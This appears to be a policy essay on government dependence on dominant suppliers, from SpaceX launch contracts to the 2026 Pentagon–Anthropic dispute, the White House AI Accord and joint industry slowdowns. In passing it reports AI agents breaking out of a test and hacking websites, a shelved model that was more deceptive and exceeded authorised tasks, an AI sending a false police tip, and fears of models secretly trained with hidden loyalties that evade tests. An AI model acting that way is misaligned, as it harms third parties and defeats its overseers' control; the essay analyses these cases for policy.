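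| Company | Missions | Expected value | Average per mission | Main rocket in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.92 billion | $212 million | Falcon 9, flying |
| ULA | 19 | $5.37 billion | $282 million | Vulcan, grounded |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.39 billion | $341 million | New Glenn, grounded |

If SpaceX flew all 54 missions at its own average price, the total would be about $11.4 billion, $2.3 billion less than the government expects to pay. That difference, about a sixth of the programme's expected cost, is a rough estimate of what the government pays to have alternatives. It is rough because some missions are harder than others, and because SpaceX would have less reason to keep its price down if it had no rivals.

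The government buys about 30 easier missions separately, which gives newer companies a way in (Breaking Defense, 2025). In July 2026, the Space Force added two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity, to the list of companies that can compete for its launches (Novelly, 2026, *Space Force adds two startups to military's growing list*).

The planned division gave SpaceX 52% of the demanding missions, but it received 12 of the first 16 orders, or 75%. It won seven of the first nine, according to Space Systems Command, and five of the next seven, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards ULA, SpaceX $1 Billion for Seven Launches*. Blue Origin received none of the 16.

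### How far rivals could replace SpaceX in 2026

Both rivals then had accidents. On 28 May 2026 a New Glenn exploded on its launch pad during an engine test (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket explodes during prelaunch testing at Cape Canaveral*). ULA's Vulcan had already stopped flying military missions in February because of a booster problem. On 15 November a Vulcan failed ten minutes into a commercial flight carrying 40 of Amazon's internet satellites (Novelly, 2026, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*). By then, 26 of the 54 missions were due to go to companies whose rockets could not fly.

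The Space Force coped by giving more work to SpaceX. In the spring, while engineers investigated Vulcan, it moved a navigation satellite from ULA to SpaceX (Space Systems Command's *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline*). ISS Tracker's *Another GPS launch shifts from ULA to SpaceX as Vulcan investigation continues* (2026) counts three earlier navigation satellites that were moved the same way. In October the Space Force moved six more launches, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). In 2003 the government had taken launches from the leader to punish it, but in 2026 it moved launches from the weaker company to the leader because it needed the satellites in orbit.

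SpaceX wants to stop flying Falcon 9, the rocket that the government depends on. It accepts no Falcon 9 bookings beyond the end of 2028 because it is moving to Starship, a much larger vehicle (Dominik, 2026, *A New Era for Space Launch?*). By late October, Starship had flown 14 times and put payloads into orbit once. Politico reported that many military satellites are not designed to fit Starship.

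The Space Force recently tried to order launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered a rocket, according to a Politico report cited in InternetUA's *SpaceX може залишити Пентагон без ракет для запуску супутників* (2026). The article adds that two of the missions were for a network that relays data and tracks missiles. SpaceX had a commercial reason to decline, and a company may lawfully turn down an order. Still, this is the clearest refusal in this history, and the government could use neither of the two alternatives it had paid for.

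Newcomers will not fix this quickly. The market research firm Quilty Space, whose figures Novelly reports, found that established rocket makers usually flew new rockets two to four years late, and that new companies averaged fewer than three launches a year in their first five years. SpaceX's 28 missions come to between five and six a year, so two successful newcomers could just about replace it on the demanding military missions if they flew nothing else. Even before the Vulcan failure, Quilty expected a worldwide shortage of about 150 medium and heavy launches through 2030.

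The Space Force is more confident. It told Novelly that it uses several providers so that no single change of rocket can endanger national security, and that it expects them to launch its missions in the coming months. Blue Origin hopes to fly again in January. If both rivals recover, the government will again be able to move a launch to another provider, though it may wait years for a slot.

### Refusal, pressure and a merger with an AI company

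SpaceX's lead made it easy for the company to refuse customers, who had no other supplier, and also let it put pressure on the government. Musk's angry threat to stop flying Dragon frightened officials because no American substitute existed, and the reported review suggests that the lack of substitutes protected most of his contracts. Neither side carried out its largest threat. Dragon kept flying and Trump left the contracts in place, probably because each side would have seriously damaged itself by following through. SpaceX now plans to phase out Dragon as Starship takes over, according to Slashdot's *As 'Falcon Heavy' Launches, SpaceX Plans Dragon and Falcon 9 Phase Out* (2026), so it may still end Dragon flights, but more slowly and for ordinary business reasons.

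Boeing did not need a lead over its competitors to evade the government. It kept documents from the Air Force for years while it had an equally strong rival, and that rival mattered only once investigators knew the facts. No company in this history came close to seizing power, and a rocket company would be badly equipped to do so.

A government can probably change AI models faster than rockets, because changing models doesn't require building a launch pad. The three leading AI developers are also much more closely matched than SpaceX is with ULA or Blue Origin. But a list of approved suppliers can quickly shrink to one, as it did for rockets. A government that wants a real alternative has to keep using another supplier and check that it could take over the work at short notice.

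In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. The government could replace Grok with a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so judged by its models' capabilities, xAI has little leverage. But SpaceX has a great deal because it launches the country's satellites, and an official who wanted to fine xAI, inspect its models or cancel its contracts would now have to take that into account. Nobody has shown that SpaceX has used its rockets to protect its AI business, but competition among AI developers would do little to stop it from doing so.

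## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

Officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts in June 2025 found that they mostly could not replace the company. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Anthropic's AI, but this time another supplier was ready to take the company's place. Anthropic's conduct was an open refusal, the mildest of the four degrees of action against a government.

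### Two forbidden uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the history, most of which neither side disputed. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and strike a target by itself.

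In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

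Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

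Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed it.

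### How quickly OpenAI stepped in

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that he shared Anthropic's red lines and wanted to calm the dispute. That Friday afternoon he told a company meeting that a deal was taking shape. OpenAI already had a $200 million Pentagon contract, but only for unclassified work. Anthropic had been the first AI lab on the classified networks, through the software company Palantir, so replacing it there required installing a new system as well as signing a contract.

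OpenAI's new contract allows "all lawful purposes", much the same wording Anthropic had refused. But *Our agreement with the Department of War* also describes technical limits. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, behind safety software that it runs and can update. It does not supply them for devices in the field, where somebody might build them into an autonomous weapon. OpenAI also has its own red lines, including mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

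Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that critics asked why the Pentagon had accepted from OpenAI what it had just rejected from Anthropic. One likely reason is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing American law and Pentagon policy, some of which the Pentagon can rewrite. Anthropic wanted its two limits to apply regardless of what the law allowed.

OpenAI took the contract, but *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that it also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk. About 70 OpenAI employees signed a letter of solidarity with Anthropic.

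Removing Claude took longer than signing its replacement. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave departments 180 days to remove it. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. The military evidently could not immediately do without Claude. Civilian agencies moved faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

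Even six months is quick compared with space launch, where the missions that the Air Force took from Boeing in 2003 were not due to move until 2006. But the civilian agencies never had to finish replacing Claude. On 26 March the California court suspended the measures before it, and the government then allowed its employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to Broadband Breakfast. It is therefore unclear how well the agencies would have managed without Claude for years.

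### Who should set the limits

Hegseth appealed to democratic authority, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Congress can ban a weapon or a kind of surveillance, but neither Congress nor voters can dismiss Amodei. If suppliers set the rules, the limits on the military would also depend on which company had won the contract. Commanders can hardly plan an operation that depends on calling a supplier for permission, but Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines.

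Anthropic argued that a supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The company had tested Claude and knew where it failed. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could just decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A company that thinks the law has fallen behind the technology can lobby for a new law, but until one passes, it can only refuse to take part.

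Both principles can hold if a government responds to a refusal by buying from another company. Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier. The parties disagreed about whether Hegseth could also label Anthropic a danger to national security and bar other companies from using its technology in their work for the Pentagon.

### Two courts disagree

The designation rested on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

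| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the ban | One after the ban was enough |
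| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government's justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or see what the Pentagon asks the model to do. The government offered no evidence against this. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin traced this distrust mainly to the company's statements in the press.

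The government's own behaviour weakened its case. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential to national security, and the day after the formal designation Michael was still trying to close a deal. Hegseth's public ban on all business with Anthropic also went much further than the law allowed. According to hearing notes published by the legal affairs site Lawfare, a Justice Department lawyer acknowledged that Hegseth had no authority beyond the procurement measures in the statute.

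In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Its judges described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI during a military conflict. In September two of the three judges upheld the designation. They did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the other law, which they considered narrower, but they disagreed with her about Hegseth's motive, finding that he had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term.

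### When influence over a model is a security risk

The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), ruled against the company because of how it makes Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes several of the main passages. The reasoning runs as follows:

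1. The 2018 law applies when anyone at all might "manipulate" how a product is built or run in a way that would "deny" its use. Katsas read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and on more than one occasion its restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.
3. The company's motive is irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."
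4. Anthropic may be unable to change a model that the Pentagon has installed, but the Pentagon will need newer ones, and Anthropic shapes each of them in training.
5. Checking every use of Claude by every major contractor would have been slow and uncertain, so Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead.

The evidence for the second step was not strong. The government repeatedly cited an incident in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with officials to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a dispute over a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role, and Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic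 suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's own moral judgements, whatever the contract allowed. This is a version of the hidden loyalty in Forethought's coup scenario. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every model before using it, including on realistic military tasks. Such tests should catch a model that refuses ordinary orders, but they are much less reassuring about a model its developer has trained to hide something. This general worry is more serious than the evidence against Anthropic, since nobody showed that the company had trained a model this way or planned to.

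Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because in the law it follows words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She did not think Congress had meant to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She objected that under the majority's reading, any supplier willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon disliked would automatically be a security risk. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

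Her warning seems to apply to OpenAI. Anthropic cannot alter a model after the Pentagon has installed it, whereas OpenAI runs and updates the safety software around its own model. If good intentions are irrelevant, OpenAI seems to have a more direct way to "deny" a function than Anthropic did. OpenAI would then depend heavily on the secretary's continued approval. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, sees a similar risk for contractors generally. Its lawyer Burke Kappler warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that a law against malicious foreign espionage could now be used to coerce suppliers.

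On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary of war "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the designation stands for now. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

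### What the rivals changed

Close competitors made it easier for the government to punish Anthropic. Hegseth mentioned them when he delivered his ultimatum, and one of them signed a contract on the day the ultimatum expired. This supports the claim that rivals strengthen a government's position, but it does not prove that they decided the outcome, because Hegseth was angry enough that he might have acted anyway.

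Most of the threatened damage was to Anthropic's business outside its agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's maximum yearly value. The government could threaten such a loss because so many of Anthropic's customers also worked for the government. Rivals also strengthened the government's position, because a contractor that dropped Claude could buy a similar model from one of them.

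The same competition weakened a company that was trying to limit what the state could do. Competition makes a single company's refusal less effective, whether the refusal protects the public or harms it. Officials could turn to another developer if one company's leaders were trying to take power, but they could also do so if a company refused to help them spy on citizens.

Punishing one developer for refusing could also make others less likely to refuse. In the earlier example, the chance that all four developers declined a request was 0.16%. If Anthropic's treatment made the other three half as likely to decline, that chance would fall to 0.02%. Developers could avoid this by refusing jointly. Employees of OpenAI and Google did support Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

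Anthropic soon had something the government wanted. In April it announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials on it. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using the model around then. Officials were willing to work with a company that their lawyers were calling untrustworthy. But Anthropic did not get the two restrictions, and the Pentagon did not withdraw the designation. The company also provided much of the help for free, and an injunction already protected it in California, so the episode is only modest evidence that a better model brings bargaining power.

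### If Anthropic had been the only supplier

A government that dislikes a supplier's limits can accept them, switch to another supplier or compel the first one to drop them. Suppose it scores the drawbacks of each choice on a common scale, using invented figures. It gives switching to a close rival a 15, mostly for moving systems and retraining staff, and doing without a sole supplier a 70. It gives compulsion a 30 for lawsuits, delays and lost goodwill.

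| Situation | Accept the limits | Switch or do without | Compel | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals | 20 | 15 | 30 | Switch |
| Sole supplier | 20 | 70 | 30 | Accept |
| Sole supplier, limits obstruct a war | 50 | 70 | 30 | Compel |

If the company has close rivals, it can insist only on limits that place a burden of less than 15 on the government. As a sole supplier, it can insist on limits with a burden of up to 30, but not up to 70, because compelling the company is less of a burden to the government than doing without it. Being indispensable therefore increases a company's bargaining power only to the extent that the government finds it hard to compel the company.

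Hegseth was willing to consider compelling Anthropic even though he had other vendors. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to give defence orders priority. The government never invoked it against Anthropic, so no court had to decide whether it could make an AI company drop its conditions. Trump's threat of criminal consequences applied to the months when the Pentagon still needed Claude. At that point, the government's dependence on Claude made it more threatening rather than more willing to compromise.

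Anthropic's two limits would have been fairly easy to override. They existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means to enforce them or see how the Pentagon used Claude. If the government had obtained a valid order setting those terms aside, it could have kept using the model it had already installed. Anthropic could have sued, as it did over the designation. But a court was hesitant to interfere in April, when the military had alternatives, and might have been more hesitant if the military had none.

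Overriding limits that a developer has trained into a model would be much harder. The government would need the company's researchers to retrain it, and they could resign, work slowly or do the job badly. The government would also have to trust the retrained model. Pentagon officials already feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model it was selling willingly, so they would have had more reason to distrust one they had forced it to retrain. With no comparable developer to examine the model, they would have had to rely on their own tests or on Anthropic's word.

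## Rival AI companies' joint commitments in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic. In December, the two companies issued a joint statement. Competitors that act together could slow a dangerous race, but they could also leave a government with no alternative supplier when they all disagree with it.

### The call to slow down together

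At Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but Fudenberg and Koh quote him as adding that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Until someone can enforce a pause, a company can promise to stop if its competitors do and still carry on as before.

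In July, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) notes that Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, not to stop.

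Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all agreed publicly that same day. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would require.

Some critics suspected self-interest. Trent thinks slowing frontier development protects the companies already at the frontier. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning that race. He also doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

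A general slowdown favours whoever is ahead, which is why the Soviet Union rejected the arms freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. The leading AI companies were much closer to one another than the superpowers were then, so none of the top three would have been stuck far behind. Supporting a slowdown also required little of them, because it did not bind any of them to a particular speed.

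### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact with President Trump. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits.

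| Layer | Task | Weakness as a check on the company's own leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | The leaders' own staff run them |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls work | The leaders can reassign or dismiss its members |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | The company chooses and pays it |
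| Independent board committee | Review the auditors' reports | It need not tell the government what it learns |

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The pact is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, although it leaves room for later laws. It doesn't name any auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Trump called the pact "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it. Görgen points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026) that no public authority receives the audit reports.

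These controls are mainly meant to catch models that misbehave, such as agents that break into other people's computers, but they could also catch a disloyal executive. An auditor who found a hidden loyalty in a model could tell the board committee, and the board could dismiss the chief executive. This would protect against a seizure of power if the directors were independent and the auditor had seen the company's strongest models. It would protect much less against evasion, because a board that wanted to protect the company could keep the finding to itself.

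Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But none of the four layers lets one company examine another's models. Competitors haven't caught the most embarrassing failures either. OpenAI didn't notice when its agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen reports that researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions.

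### Would the audits slow the race?

Gan applied his model of three racing labs to the Accord. In the model, labs race mainly because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others. The Accord doesn't change that incentive. Turning the four layers into law wouldn't slow the race either, because each lab would still choose its own pace.

The audits could still make the race safer. Suppose they make safety research 25% more productive. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace. But because going fast has become less dangerous, the labs raise the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 61%. This cancels about a quarter of the improvement, leaving the chance of catastrophe at 66%. If safety research became twice as productive, the chance would fall to 44%, even with the labs racing as fast as the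 model allows.

This is the best argument for the Accord, and it comes from a paper that critics could quote against it. The argument depends on audits improving safety work, which Gan did not measure. Some companies were already taking some of the promised steps, so the Accord may have added little. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg defended it as "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the harm.

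Gan's model also leaves out the possibility that an audit slows a company down, at least for a while, because the auditor finds an AI model unsafe and the company holds it back. The Accord does not require companies to hold such models back, but OpenAI had just done so voluntarily.

### OpenAI holds back a model

On 28 September, the day before the White House meeting, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training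 a model".

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. By 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1, the new model was roughly level with Anthropic's best. OpenAI had not fallen behind, even though it had held back a product while its competitors kept going.

By Gan's numbers, if one of three evenly matched labs falls a month behind, its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 32%, and if it falls a year behind, to about 17%. So a company can briefly delay a bad model to fix it without much reducing its chance of winning, but the experience of GPT-6.1 is little evidence of whether it would accept a delay of a year.

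OpenAI faced a lawsuit and public anger over its agents' break-ins that month, which may have put more pressure on it than competition did. Customers also have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions, so shelving the model may have been good business. OpenAI could still use the model internally.

The New York Times reported on the day of the Accord that OpenAI employees had warned managers, months before the Hugging Face attack, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. In Görgen's account of the report, managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. This is more direct evidence of racing than most models of AI races provide, though it comes from one company and from employees who disagreed with their managers. The warnings concerned accidents, but a company that rushes its tests for escaping agents might also miss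 a model that someone has secretly trained to obey them.

### When a joint slowdown looks like a cartel

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

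Cartel members usually agree to limit production so that they can charge more. An agreement to improve chatbots more slowly would be similar, since subscribers would wait longer for better ones. But American antitrust law distinguishes an agreement from separate decisions that happen to match. Any of these companies could lawfully slow down on its own, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of an agreement. There was also little sign of a slowdown, since Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November.

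Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

Guidance might be enough for shared safety tests. Gan notes that the Justice Department already judges some joint research and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. A common speed limit is a harder case. It makes the race much safer in Gan's model, but the limit is set to maximise the companies' combined payoff, as a cartel would set it. The model leaves out prices and what customers lose by waiting, so it can't show that companies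 would choose the pace that is best for the public.

For a government worried about defiance, the greater risk is that executives who may lawfully meet to discuss how fast to develop AI could also discuss which government demands to refuse. A broad exemption would make such talks harder to challenge, while guidance limited to safety tests and incidents would leave executives open to prosecution if they went beyond those topics.

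### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, which protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography and had told the government, though they say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

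On 5 December the companies answered with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

It is not clear that the companies defied the government. The NSA reportedly made a request, which a company may lawfully decline, and the account comes from a newspaper rather than a published order. The companies announced no pause, but this does not prove they refused, since they might have paused some work quietly or still have been negotiating. They also did part of what the agency reportedly wanted by restricting access. At most, they openly refused a request after volunteering the information themselves.

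There were also respectable reasons to continue. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. A pause would have delayed repairs to weaknesses that a foreign developer might also find.

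The episode shows close competitors taking a common public position on a government request. In February the Pentagon could respond to one company's refusal by signing with another. Rivals are much less useful to a government that wants research to stop, because it needs only one company to agree to supply a service but all of them to agree to stop a line of research. If three developers each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the government has a 99% chance of finding a supplier but only a 51% chance of getting a complete pause.

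Suppose the companies decide together, so that they all agree or all refuse, and they still agree 80% of the time. The government then gets its pause more often than it would if they decided separately, but in the other 20% of cases it cannot find a supplier either. Whether it gets a pause or a supplier therefore depends on a single decision by the bloc.

Restricting the findings also has a downside. A few people at two companies now know about weaknesses in cryptography that almost nobody else can study. They had good reasons to keep these weaknesses secret, but this is still a form of exclusive access. Forethought expected that danger to arise from one company's lead, but two close competitors can also create it if they withhold the same thing.

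### A brake on the race or a bloc against the government

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a body of their own, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They plan to launch it by early 2027. Görgen reports that Altman told employees the labs would have to create it without the government. The body's planned tasks include deciding how companies report incidents.

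That task matters because a government can't respond to incidents it doesn't know about. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June. According to Görgen, the company learned of it in August, told the Australian government on 10 September through a public mailbox, and days later left it off a published list of incidents. This could have an innocent explanation, such as confusion inside the company. But if competitors write the reporting rules together, they may all agree to the rules least likely to embarrass them, whereas without common rules a more open company can at least make the others look bad.

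The US government has kept its authority over AI companies. In June Trump signed an order for a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Parekh writes that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days that month and then restricted access to OpenAI's. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that reporting security incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, note that this differed strikingly from the voluntary system Trump had endorsed weeks earlier.

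A government that can take models off the market isn't facing an overpowering bloc. But the Accord's signatories are not all developers. Nvidia, which also signed, sells most of the world's AI chips, so a government that wanted to cut off a developer's computing power would need Nvidia's help. Nobody has shown that Nvidia would refuse, and Huang's dissent in September suggests that the signatories are not united. If they ever did unite, the usual outside checks on a developer would weaken together.

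An agreement to slow AI development need not have this effect if its members don't control it. A public authority could set the limit on the pace of development, or at least approve it and change it later. The authority could also receive audit reports directly, so that a company's board could not withhold them. Each company would stay free to negotiate with the government alone and to report a competitor that cheated. The agreement would then bind the companies only on the pace of development, not on how they deal with the government. Under the Accord, by contrast, the companies set the standards, and each company's own board committee oversees the results.

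Verification would have to cover unreleased AI systems, because hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If an evaluator protected trade secrets by reporting only whether each company was keeping to the limit, the authority would need the power to examine all the evidence when it had reason to doubt the report.

An American authority could not check foreign developers. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which Government.nl published on 10 November, says that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump told reporters he had not wanted to go much further, "because we're leading."

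A public authority strong enough to break up a bloc could also misuse its power. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 trying to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the same officials could decide how fast Anthropic developed its models, they could offer it a faster pace in return for obedience. Companies would have less to fear if the body that set the limit were independent of the departments that buy AI, applied the same limit to every developer, and had to defend its decisions in court. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Congress has not yet passed a law creating such a body.
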